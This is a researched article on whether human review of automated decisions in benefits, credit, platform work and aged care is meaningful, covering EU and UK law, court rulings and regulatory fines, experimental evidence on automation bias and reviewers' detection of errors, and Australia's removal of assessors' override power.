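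An agency can exploit the word "solely" by adding a person who approves everything, the evasion that Green described. Under 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and the reviewer should consider several sources of information. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went further with draft guidance under which reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The draft covers the reviewer's conduct as well as abilities, but a regulator would still have to show that a particular case warranted an override.

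Levitina's main criticism is that the GDPR requires organisations to provide human intervention but sets no standard for its quality. Affected people have to accept whatever reviewer the organisation provides.

She also writes that organisations must explain the logic of automated decisions that fall under Article 22, but that an organisation that considers its human review meaningful may conclude that the article does not apply and tell people nothing about the system. The affected person then has little chance of discovering that the review was a formality. People may also not know their rights. PPC Land mentions a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

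Even a perfectly run Article 22 process only gives the affected person a hearing before someone who can change the decision, and the reviewer may listen carefully and still be wrong. Other GDPR rules come closer to regulating results, such as the rule that personal data must be accurate. Someone refused because of an outdated employment record could invoke that rule, but the woman with the funeral money could not.

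### Scores that others rely on

Automated decisions often pass through two organisations. For example, a credit agency calculates a score, and a bank uses it to accept or refuse a loan. The agency can argue that it doesn't make the decision, and the bank can argue that a human made it because a loan officer signed the letter.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency to explain the calculation and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. A German court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

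The Court of Justice held that a credit score produced automatically by the German agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score largely determined the outcome for the applicant. The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank to explain the score, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

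A loan officer's involvement therefore did not by itself show that the decision wasn't automated. Courts must examine how much the officer relied on the score, which resembles the EDPS's advice to presume that a system is automated if staff rely heavily on it. The ruling did not define how strong the reliance must be. It covers a bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores, but might not cover one that refuses 70% after reading their files.

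The judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers. The ruling left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, and did not ban credit scores. Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other scoring systems. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

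### Token reviewers at Uber and Ola

In a group of judgments on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at what reviewers do in practice. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to learn how the companies' systems assessed them.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. It argued that employees in its Kraków office had examined the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this as meaningful human involvement. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers before Uber deactivated their accounts.

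Ola used driver profiles and a score for the probability of fraud, which could affect the rides it offered a driver. The court treated this too as automated decision-making and ordered Ola to explain it.

These rulings make Article 22 more demanding in practice, because they place the burden of proof on the company. The company has to show what its reviewers knew and did, and an organisation chart with a review team on it is not sufficient evidence. It does not have to show that the reviewers reached the right conclusion, so an honest driver might still lose his account if a well-qualified employee hears his explanation and misjudges it.

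### The 2026 fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. More than 170 drivers had first complained in France through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022.

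According to the authority, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it detected signs of fraud or when customers rated them too low. If the low ratings continued, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while deactivated. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, attributes the breach to the "complete absence of human intervention". In the cases before the Amsterdam court, the court had found some human involvement, but too little.

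Uber disputes some of this and denies ever automating permanent deactivations, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said its suspensions for suspected fraud, such as for needless detours that raised the fare, were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. It also told the Associated Press (2026) that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

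The regulator agrees that the violations have ended, but this does not excuse them. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and does not appear to include temporary suspensions over suspected fraud. Even if the total is small, Article 22 protects each driver individually, so the number matters more for the size of the fine than for whether there was a breach.

Uber's other arguments could matter more. If employees really made the permanent decisions, Article 22 did not prohibit those decisions. And if a suspension lasted only an hour, a court might doubt that it significantly affected the driver. The authority answers that a blocked driver cannot earn, which is most persuasive for suspensions that cost a day's income or more.

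The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary in October 2026. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn large fines of this kind after years of litigation.

The authority did not need to prove that any suspension was undeserved, because even a driver who had cheated customers was entitled to a human decision. If an employee with real power over the decision had examined every case, the company would not have breached Article 22, even if the same honest drivers had lost their accounts. The fine puts strong pressure on companies to employ reviewers, but much less on them to change a rating threshold that treats drivers unfairly.

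Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the right it contains into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land explains that a company could then rely on automation alone even if a person could have taken the decision. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents EU governments, appeared to drop this change. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start only once the European Parliament has a position too.

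### The UK's Article 22C

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards in the new Article 22C, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Organisations must give people information about decisions that affect them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

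These safeguards apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so they do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if an AI system materially influenced them. Suppose two claimants lose the same benefit for the same mistaken reason. A program refuses the first claimant without anyone looking at his file. An official reads an AI system's recommendation to refuse the second, considers her file for ten minutes and agrees. Only the first claimant has a right under Article 22C to put his case to a person, although both have suffered the same loss.

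The distinction makes sense if the official's involvement protects claimants as well as the safeguards it replaces. That may be true when the official can speak to the claimant. It is less convincing when the official sees the same incomplete data as the program, because neither stage then includes the claimant's own account. EU law has a similar gap, since Article 22 of the GDPR also stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved.

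The public authority remains legally responsible for decisions its officials make with AI. The second claimant may still have an ordinary right of appeal. Huq argues that the common-law duty to inquire requires authorities to check whether an AI system is suitable and reliable before relying on it.

Neither version of the article requires a correct decision. The UK version mainly changes when a person has to be involved. EU organisations normally need a reviewer before a significant decision takes effect, while UK ones can often wait until somebody complains. Fewer cases will reach a reviewer in the UK because not everyone complains.

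### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive applies to automated systems that take or support decisions about these workers, including systems that don't use AI.

Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, and the platform cannot argue that a suspension was too short to matter. It would therefore forbid the kind of automatic suspension for which the Dutch authority fined Uber, without the dispute over whether the effects were significant.

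Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection addresses the EDPS's concern that reviewers may be afraid to override a system. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, and if necessary change the system or stop using it.

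Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that a system made or supported, and a platform that suspends them must give written reasons. They can then request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

A driver makes a long detour around a flooded road, and the software flags the trip as possible fraud. A trained employee examines the route and, not knowing about the flood, suspends the driver. Because the employee had real authority and used it, Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's Article 22C probably do not help the driver. Under the Directive, he learns the reason, can send in a report of the flood and is entitled to correction if the suspension infringed his rights.

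The Directive goes further towards requiring an acceptable outcome than the other laws discussed here, but only when the outcome infringes a legal right. Suppose a platform's contract lawfully allows it to suspend anyone whose average rating falls below 4.6, and a driver's rating falls below that because passengers dislike his accent. If he can show discrimination, the platform has to correct the decision. If his rating falls because he works at night, when passengers are more often drunk and bad-tempered, the suspension may not infringe any of his rights. The reviewer could still make an exception, but the Directive does not require the platform to grant one.

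### New Zealand and Australia

Some legislatures are making it easier to automate decisions in the benefits system. New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill came before parliament for its first reading at the end of May 2026. The opposition Green Party (2026) said the bill would allow any decision on benefits to be automated. The party argued that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs to put food on the table in a given week, or whether the rules fit the family's situation, and that case workers exist to make such judgements.

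This account comes from an opponent, and how persuasive it is depends on the decision being automated. A program can raise every pension by the same percentage without anyone judging a family's needs. But for an emergency grant to replace a broken refrigerator, an official has to decide whether the family can manage without one. A power broad enough to cover both lets the agency choose which kind of decision to automate.

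In Australia, a 2026 bill would expand automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 already lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the department head's own.

Such a clause determines who legally made a decision, so a claimant can challenge a computer's refusal in the same way as an official's. It does not by itself require a capable reviewer before the refusal, and it does not make a wrong refusal lawful. Robodebt's averaging, for example, would have been unlawful whether a computer or an official had done it.

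## Can a reviewer notice that an outcome is wrong?

The law can give reviewers the power to reverse an output, but they will use it only if they notice that something is wrong. A malfunction often produces a visible error, such as a negative income or a claimant with two dates of birth. When a system works as designed, even an unlawful or unethical output is consistent with the data and the rule, so a reviewer who checks only for that consistency will find no error.

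Spotting such an outcome in a single file and spotting a pattern across many files are different tasks.

### Spotting a wrong outcome in a single case

A reviewer could not find the mistake from the bank statement of the woman with the funeral money, because the statement doesn't show what the deposits were for. In other cases the file contains the relevant facts, but the reviewer needs a different standard to see the problem. A Robodebt file could contain both the annual income from the tax records and the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. A reviewer who knew that each fortnight counted separately under the law could have seen that averaging the annual income proved nothing. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials could see how small some shortfalls were next to the repayments, but they believed the law left them no choice.

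Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer searches for cues that something is wrong. They expect monitoring to work less well when cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

People can notice wrong outcomes fairly well when they have a clear standard. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught online participants a company's rule that an employee deserves a pay rise if the average of three performance scores is above 3.5. In the first study, 247 participants then judged 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged those they suspected of bias. For each decision they saw the employee's name, portrait and scores. The decisions were close calls, and participants judged each in roughly five seconds. The estimates imply that a typical participant flagged about three quarters of the decisions that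 broke the rule and about one in six of those that followed it.

But the participants were looking for departures from the rule, and an outcome that was designed into the system doesn't depart from it. Jakob and colleagues divide the judgement into two steps. The observer first works out what a fair decision would have been, then looks for a cause such as discrimination only if the actual decision differs. A reviewer who uses the program's own rule to work out the fair decision will never reach the second step. If one of the three scores had measured hours spent in the office, the rule would have marked down many parents, and participants could have applied it perfectly without flagging anything.

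Participants also suspected bias more readily when the panel had refused a pay rise than when it had granted one. This was mostly because their threshold for suspicion was lower, and they were little better at telling fair decisions from unfair ones. Reminding reviewers how much a refusal can hurt may therefore lead them to flag more decisions, including more by mistake.

Reviewers may also not realise that they have missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents whose work sometimes contained "silent" defects, which caused no visible failure. Participants often felt highly confident after missing one, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct their confidence. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The numbers are small, but they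 suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert only briefly. When a system produces unlawful or unethical outcomes while working as designed, there is rarely a visible failure to alert reviewers.

Participants who caught a defect tended to spend longer on the task, and many reviewers do not have that time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they worked out where the system tended to err, or concentrated on borderline marks. Both are sensible ways to find grading errors, but a reviewer who concentrates on borderline cases could miss the woman with the funeral money, who may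 be well above the income limit.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's irony

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output too readily, takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, for instance by confirming an unjustified refusal. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a recruiter who reads only the ten applications that a tool ranks highest will miss a better one ranked eleventh.

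The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. That experiment measured only errors of commission (following incorrect advice).

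Other studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive risk scores, found no sign that they use the scores as a shortcut. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect.

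Automation bias is not inevitable, and working conditions probably matter a great deal. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people with very little time follow an algorithm's suggestions closely. She also describes the opposite tendency. In one set of forecasting tasks, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts with up to twice the error rate. Neither tendency helps reviewers much in noticing when a system that works as designed produces a wrong outcome. For example, a judge who ignores every risk score does not notice what is wrong with any particular score.

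The design of the task can also discourage people from finding errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while financial incentives had no consistent effect. A benefits agency may create a similar problem if it requires a written justification for every override but none for an approval.

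Agreement between reviewers and a system is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the officers deferred to the program or that it was usually right. To tell which, an auditor would have to look at cases where the program was wrong.

These findings reflect Bainbridge's irony that people have to monitor a computer that does the task better than they do. Her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that a person cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at "some meta level" whether its decisions are acceptable. She concluded, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

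There is a strong argument that reviewers will struggle to notice malfunctions. A loan officer, for example, cannot recalculate a credit score based on hundreds of variables while the customer waits. The argument applies less directly when the system works as designed, because the reviewer can assume that the computer has followed its rules and concentrate on whether the result is acceptable. A person may well judge this better than the program, but only with facts or standards that the program lacks. A reviewer who applies the same rule to the same data has no such advantage and is slower.

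The human monitor Bainbridge describes also has to stay alert. According to the EDPS, vigilance declines when obvious failures are rare. For example, a reviewer who has approved 500 correct refusals has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

### Noticing a pattern across cases

A reviewer may also hope to notice from experience that a system treats groups differently. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a tool selects 30% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B. A short calculation gives the number of applicants a reviewer would have to see to detect this difference reliably.

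Let *n* be the number of applicants she sees from each group. The difference between the two selection rates she observes will vary by chance. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / *n*] = √(0.37 / *n*)

At the usual 5% significance level, she reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the tool treated both groups equally, she would then raise a false alarm one time in 20. She also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For this, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the reporting threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true difference of 0.10 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

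*n* = 2.80² × 0.37 / 0.10² ≈ 290

She therefore needs about 290 applicants from each group, or 580 in all. Smaller differences take many more cases. If the tool selected 24% of group B, exactly four fifths of the rate for group A, she would need about 855 from each group. The total would also rise, from 580 to about 1,440, if the selection rates were 30% and 20% but only one applicant in ten came from group B.

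By the same formula, a manager who fills one post from 50 applicants, 25 from each group, would detect the difference only about 13% of the time. In about a quarter of such rounds, the tool would select at least as many people from group B as from group A.

A full-time recruiter who reads 30 applications a day would see 580 in about four weeks, so the number alone does not make the task impossible. But she would have to compare only similar jobs and record each applicant's result and group, and many applications do not state ethnicity or disability. If she compared 20 characteristics, she should expect about one false alarm. An analyst with the organisation's complete records can do this much more easily, which is one reason to audit whole systems.

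A reviewer's impressions are a poor substitute for counting. In their second study, Jakob and colleagues showed some participants a panel that refused half of the deserving women a pay rise but none of the deserving men. For other participants, the roles were reversed. Afterwards participants rated how often the panel had refused deserving employees, from 0 for "never" to 6 for "always":

| What the panel did | Rating for women | Rating for men |
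|---|---|---|
| Refused half of deserving women, no deserving men | 3.54 | 2.31 |
| Refused half of deserving men, no deserving women | 2.71 | 3.14 |
| Refused deserving women and men equally often (a later study) | 3.29 | 2.94 |

Participants noticed which group the panel disadvantaged, but the gap they saw was only about a third as large when the victims were men as when they were women. They also saw a small gap when there was none. A reviewer who expects discrimination against women may therefore be too quick to find it, and may overlook a tool that marks down a less familiar group, such as people who have recently left the army.

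Whether a reviewer notices discrimination also depends on which files she receives. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports that people judging discrimination expect equal numbers in whatever list they receive and overlook what they could infer about the people missing from it. If 1,000 people from each group apply and an employer accepts 300 from group A and 200 from group B, the list of successful applicants is 60% group A. The list of rejections contains 700 people from group A and 800 from group B, a much less striking split of 47% to 53%. If the employer asks a reviewer to check only the rejections, because these do the most harm, she gets the list on which the disparity is harder to see.

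*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when no single recommendation looks wrong. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men had similarly good CVs, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. To choose only qualified candidates, participants had to pick either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

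For well-paid jobs, participants chose a white majority 49% of the time without AI recommendations. This rose to 75% when simulated recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Participants corrected a little of the extreme bias and almost none of the moderate bias. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

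In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, says, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." If anything, this understates the problem, since most participants also accepted recommendations that left out every candidate of one race. However, nobody had asked them to look for bias, and most had little hiring experience. They completed only four rounds, too few to notice a moderate bias, and following the AI never meant choosing a worse candidate. Trained reviewers told to look for bias might do better.

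A system can also give the reviewer of a single case some information about the wider pattern. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes flagging decisions that may be biased. A counterfactual check tests whether the result would change if, for example, the applicant were a man instead of a woman. A low threshold for flagging gives reviewers too many cases, a high one misses harm, and a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. The check also has to change details associated with sex, such as career gaps. If a tool marks applicants down for those gaps, changing only the applicant's recorded sex will not change the score.

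### Explanations

An explanation tells the reviewer which factors led to an output. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice bias. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some applications listed the applicant's gender, and others instead listed the university, which was sometimes a women's college. Participants saw ten applicants in each phase, and the model predicted late payment for three of the five women and two of the five men. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

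The charts helped people notice unfairness when the model used gender directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations agreed more with the biased predictions. In the university case, participants recognised the unfairness more often and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group when the researchers told them that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. That information came from an analysis of the model's overall results, and no reviewer could have worked it out from ten applications.

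Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing, as Green warned. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

When a system produces a wrong outcome by design, the explanation for it may still be true. "Refused because deposits exceeded R624" accurately describes what the South African bank check did and gives the reviewer no reason to doubt the refusal. The same sentence would be more useful to the claimant, who knows what the deposits were for. Someone who knows the law can also recognize an unlawful design from an explanation. A social security lawyer who learned that the department had divided a year's income by 26 would have had good reason to object.

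### Confidence scores and referral of uncertain cases

Many machine-learning systems can estimate how likely their output is to be correct. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers these confidence scores, though Sterz and colleagues note that studies have found inconsistent benefits. A deployer can also use the scores to decide which cases need human attention. This saves time and should catch some malfunctions and unusual cases.

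But the score only measures confidence in the prediction the system was built to make. Suppose an agency trained a model on its past decisions, and the model gives a 97% probability that the agency would refuse the woman with the funeral money. That prediction may be accurate. The probability is high because the agency has refused almost everyone with similar deposits, including others who should have received the grant. A simple rule-based program shows no uncertainty, since it only checks whether her deposits are above the limit.

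Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine two ways of handling uncertain predictions. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. If a deployer set the threshold at 0.9, the system would flag cases with a probability between about 0.32 and 0.68. The refusal of the woman with the funeral money had a probability of 97%, which gives an entropy of about 0.19, so no reviewer would see it.

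Under "selective abstention", the system hides an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. Under "selective friction", the reviewer sees the uncertain prediction with a yellow flag. Both can affect groups differently, because models tend to be less certain about people from groups that are rare in the training data. Suppose the system is too uncertain about 25% of applicants from a minority group but only 10% of the others. Under abstention, a larger share of the minority applicants would wait longer and depend on an individual official's judgement.

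The threshold itself is therefore a neutral criterion that can disadvantage a group, and Sargeant and colleagues argue that using it could amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. They consider friction easier to justify, because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer keeps the model's information. But a reviewer might mistake the flag for a warning about the applicant. Deployers could also recalibrate the model or set different thresholds for different groups. The article is a legal analysis of two hypothetical cases, consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, so it does not show how often these problems occur.

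Extra attention from a reviewer can also help an applicant. Someone with an irregular income may benefit if the reviewer telephones her. In that case, the people who lose out are those for whom the model gives a wrong result with high confidence. If a hiring model was trained on thousands of applications from women with career gaps and learned to rank them low, it may rank the next such woman low with high confidence. If the system referred only uncertain cases, the reviewer would not see her application.

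### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

The EDPS suggests that reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, as some radiologists do. Barot describes a study that supports this idea, in which doctors made diagnoses with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. The quality of the advice influenced their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed an opinion, rather than because they deferred to a machine. In other research, advice had less influence when it contradicted what people already thought.

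The method takes time, because the reviewer has to decide the whole case instead of checking a result. It also reveals disagreements between the reviewer and the program, which a supervisor can then look into. But it protects only against the influence of the program's output. If the reviewer applies the R624 limit to the same bank statement, she will independently reach the same wrong decision about the funeral money. The form should therefore use a broader question, such as "Can this person support herself?", instead of repeating the program's test, "Did deposits exceed R624?" The broader question might lead her to ask about the deposits.

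### Planted test cases

Airport security staff face a similar problem, because real weapons in luggage are rare. Some X-ray machines use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends tests like these to keep reviewers of automated decisions attentive.

An agency could plant a case about a fictional claimant who holds money for a funeral and record whether the reviewer asks about the deposits. Because the agency knows the right answer, the test would show whether reviewers can catch this kind of mistake, which an agreement rate cannot show. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that one planted case would keep reviewers alert only briefly, so the agency would need to repeat the test often. If it planted one case in 20, about 5% of the cases reviewers handle would be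 fictional.

Planted cases can include only problems someone has already thought of, and an agency that knows about a defect should usually change the rule instead. Planted cases are more useful for exceptions that a rule cannot describe well, such as money held for someone else. Reviewers cannot learn from them to recognise a small difference between groups, because no single file shows it.

### What a reviewer needs to know

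The information that would reveal a designed-in outcome depends on what is wrong with it:

| Problem | Why the file looks right | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not fit an unusual case, such as the funeral money | It omits the fact that matters | The claimant's explanation, and the purpose of the rule |
| The consequence is out of proportion, as in the Dutch affair | The rule ignores the size of the shortfall | The shortfall next to the repayment, and the family's circumstances |
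| The design is unlawful, like Robodebt's averaging | The calculation follows the specification | The formula, the statute, and data for the period that the statute covers |
| A neutral criterion disadvantages a group | Each rejected applicant failed the same test | Selection rates by group for similar jobs, and evidence of whether the criterion matters for the work |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, such as medical costs | The prediction is accurate | The definition of the target, and a separate measure of what the organisation wants, such as patients' health |

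A reviewer who checks outputs one by one sees little on her screen that would show an outcome is unlawful or unethical. To learn about unusual circumstances, she has to contact the affected person or read what they have sent. To recognize a legal defect, she needs legal training or access to someone who has it. She has to get figures about groups from an analyst with access to many cases.

Such figures can make her more attentive to individual applicants. If she knows that a hiring tool marks applicants down for career gaps, she can ask about the reason for each gap. But she cannot tell from the figures alone whom to help. In the example with 1,000 applicants from each group, selecting 30% of each group would have required choosing another 100 people from group B. All 800 rejected applicants from that group failed the same test, and she cannot use the selection rates to identify which 100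 should have passed.

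## Authority to override and responsibility for the result

A reviewer can have all the facts, conclude that an outcome is wrong and still have no power to change it. The people who assess older Australians for home care have been in this position since November 2025. They use the Integrated Assessment Tool, a rule-based program that determines how much funding a person receives. An official must approve each result but cannot legally substitute a different one.

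### From an interview to a funding level

The funding comes from the Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the tool, using one or more of 11 clinically validated tests where they apply. A complex case can take up to three hours, and assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone, according to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate hearing.

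An algorithm then turns the answers into one of eight funding levels. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe its three layers:

1. The person's functional abilities, meaning how well they manage everyday tasks.
2. How far the help they already have meets their needs.
3. "Compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help.

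Rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the first two layers. The Rules do not include the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas that estimate one quantity from several others).

Suppose a man can still wash and dress himself, but his wife, who organises his medicines, is about to have a major operation. If no structured question covers this, the assessor can record it only in a free-text field. Officials told the Senate that the algorithm does not use those fields. The assessor can use them when she writes a support plan, but by then the algorithm has fixed the amount of money.

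The funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a classification one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second algorithm determines how urgently the person needs the funding, which can matter as much as the level. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family facing a wait of ten to eleven months for a mother with a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs.

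Experts looked at completed assessments and estimated how much support each person would need. Ideally, the designers would instead have studied which services people with different needs required and whether those services worked, but the Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence of such a study. If the experts' estimates were too low, the algorithm can match them closely and still give people too little.

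After the interview, an assessment delegate, who is legally the decision-maker, approves the classification. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate is for if she cannot change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate does not decide the funding level and only checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that the entries accurately represent the person.

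### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had more authority over the results of earlier versions of the tool. They could override the result in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. Guidance from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025).

In 2023 the department ran a larger trial with about 22,000 assessments and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside funding assessments. They advised running such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. They did not examine whether it would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and they said this limited their opinion.

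Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate that the government had decided during preparations for the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Assessors received clear instructions only when the department issued a new manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. The override button remained in the software, but assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4.

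The department's legal reason was that Rule 81-10 prescribes the criteria for each level, so neither an assessor nor a delegate may approve a different level. But the government wrote the Rules and could have included a power to make exceptions. In answers prepared for assessment organisations, the department confirmed that there would be no override for First Nations people. When asked about hardship and other extenuating circumstances, it described the algorithm's three layers.

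### The case for consistency

The government's strongest argument is that people with the same needs should get the same help. Pugh told the Senate that under the previous system the outcome often depended on where people lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the home care packages that assessors approved were at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Some places may have frailer applicants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

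Money for home care is also limited. More than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. When a generous assessor raises one person's funding, others whom the assessor never meets may wait longer.

Pugh also cited the A$4 billion that accumulated unspent under the old packages as evidence that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a provider. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, attributed more recent underspending to limited provider capacity.

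The tool also cannot guarantee consistency by itself. It gives the same level for the same entries, but two assessors may enter different answers for the same person, particularly if one visits her home and the other telephones. Under the ban on overrides, assessors cannot change the result but still have discretion over the entries, which is harder to monitor. The department could have kept the override and checked how it was used, since the software already requires assessors to give a reason whenever they depart from the result.

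### Requests for review

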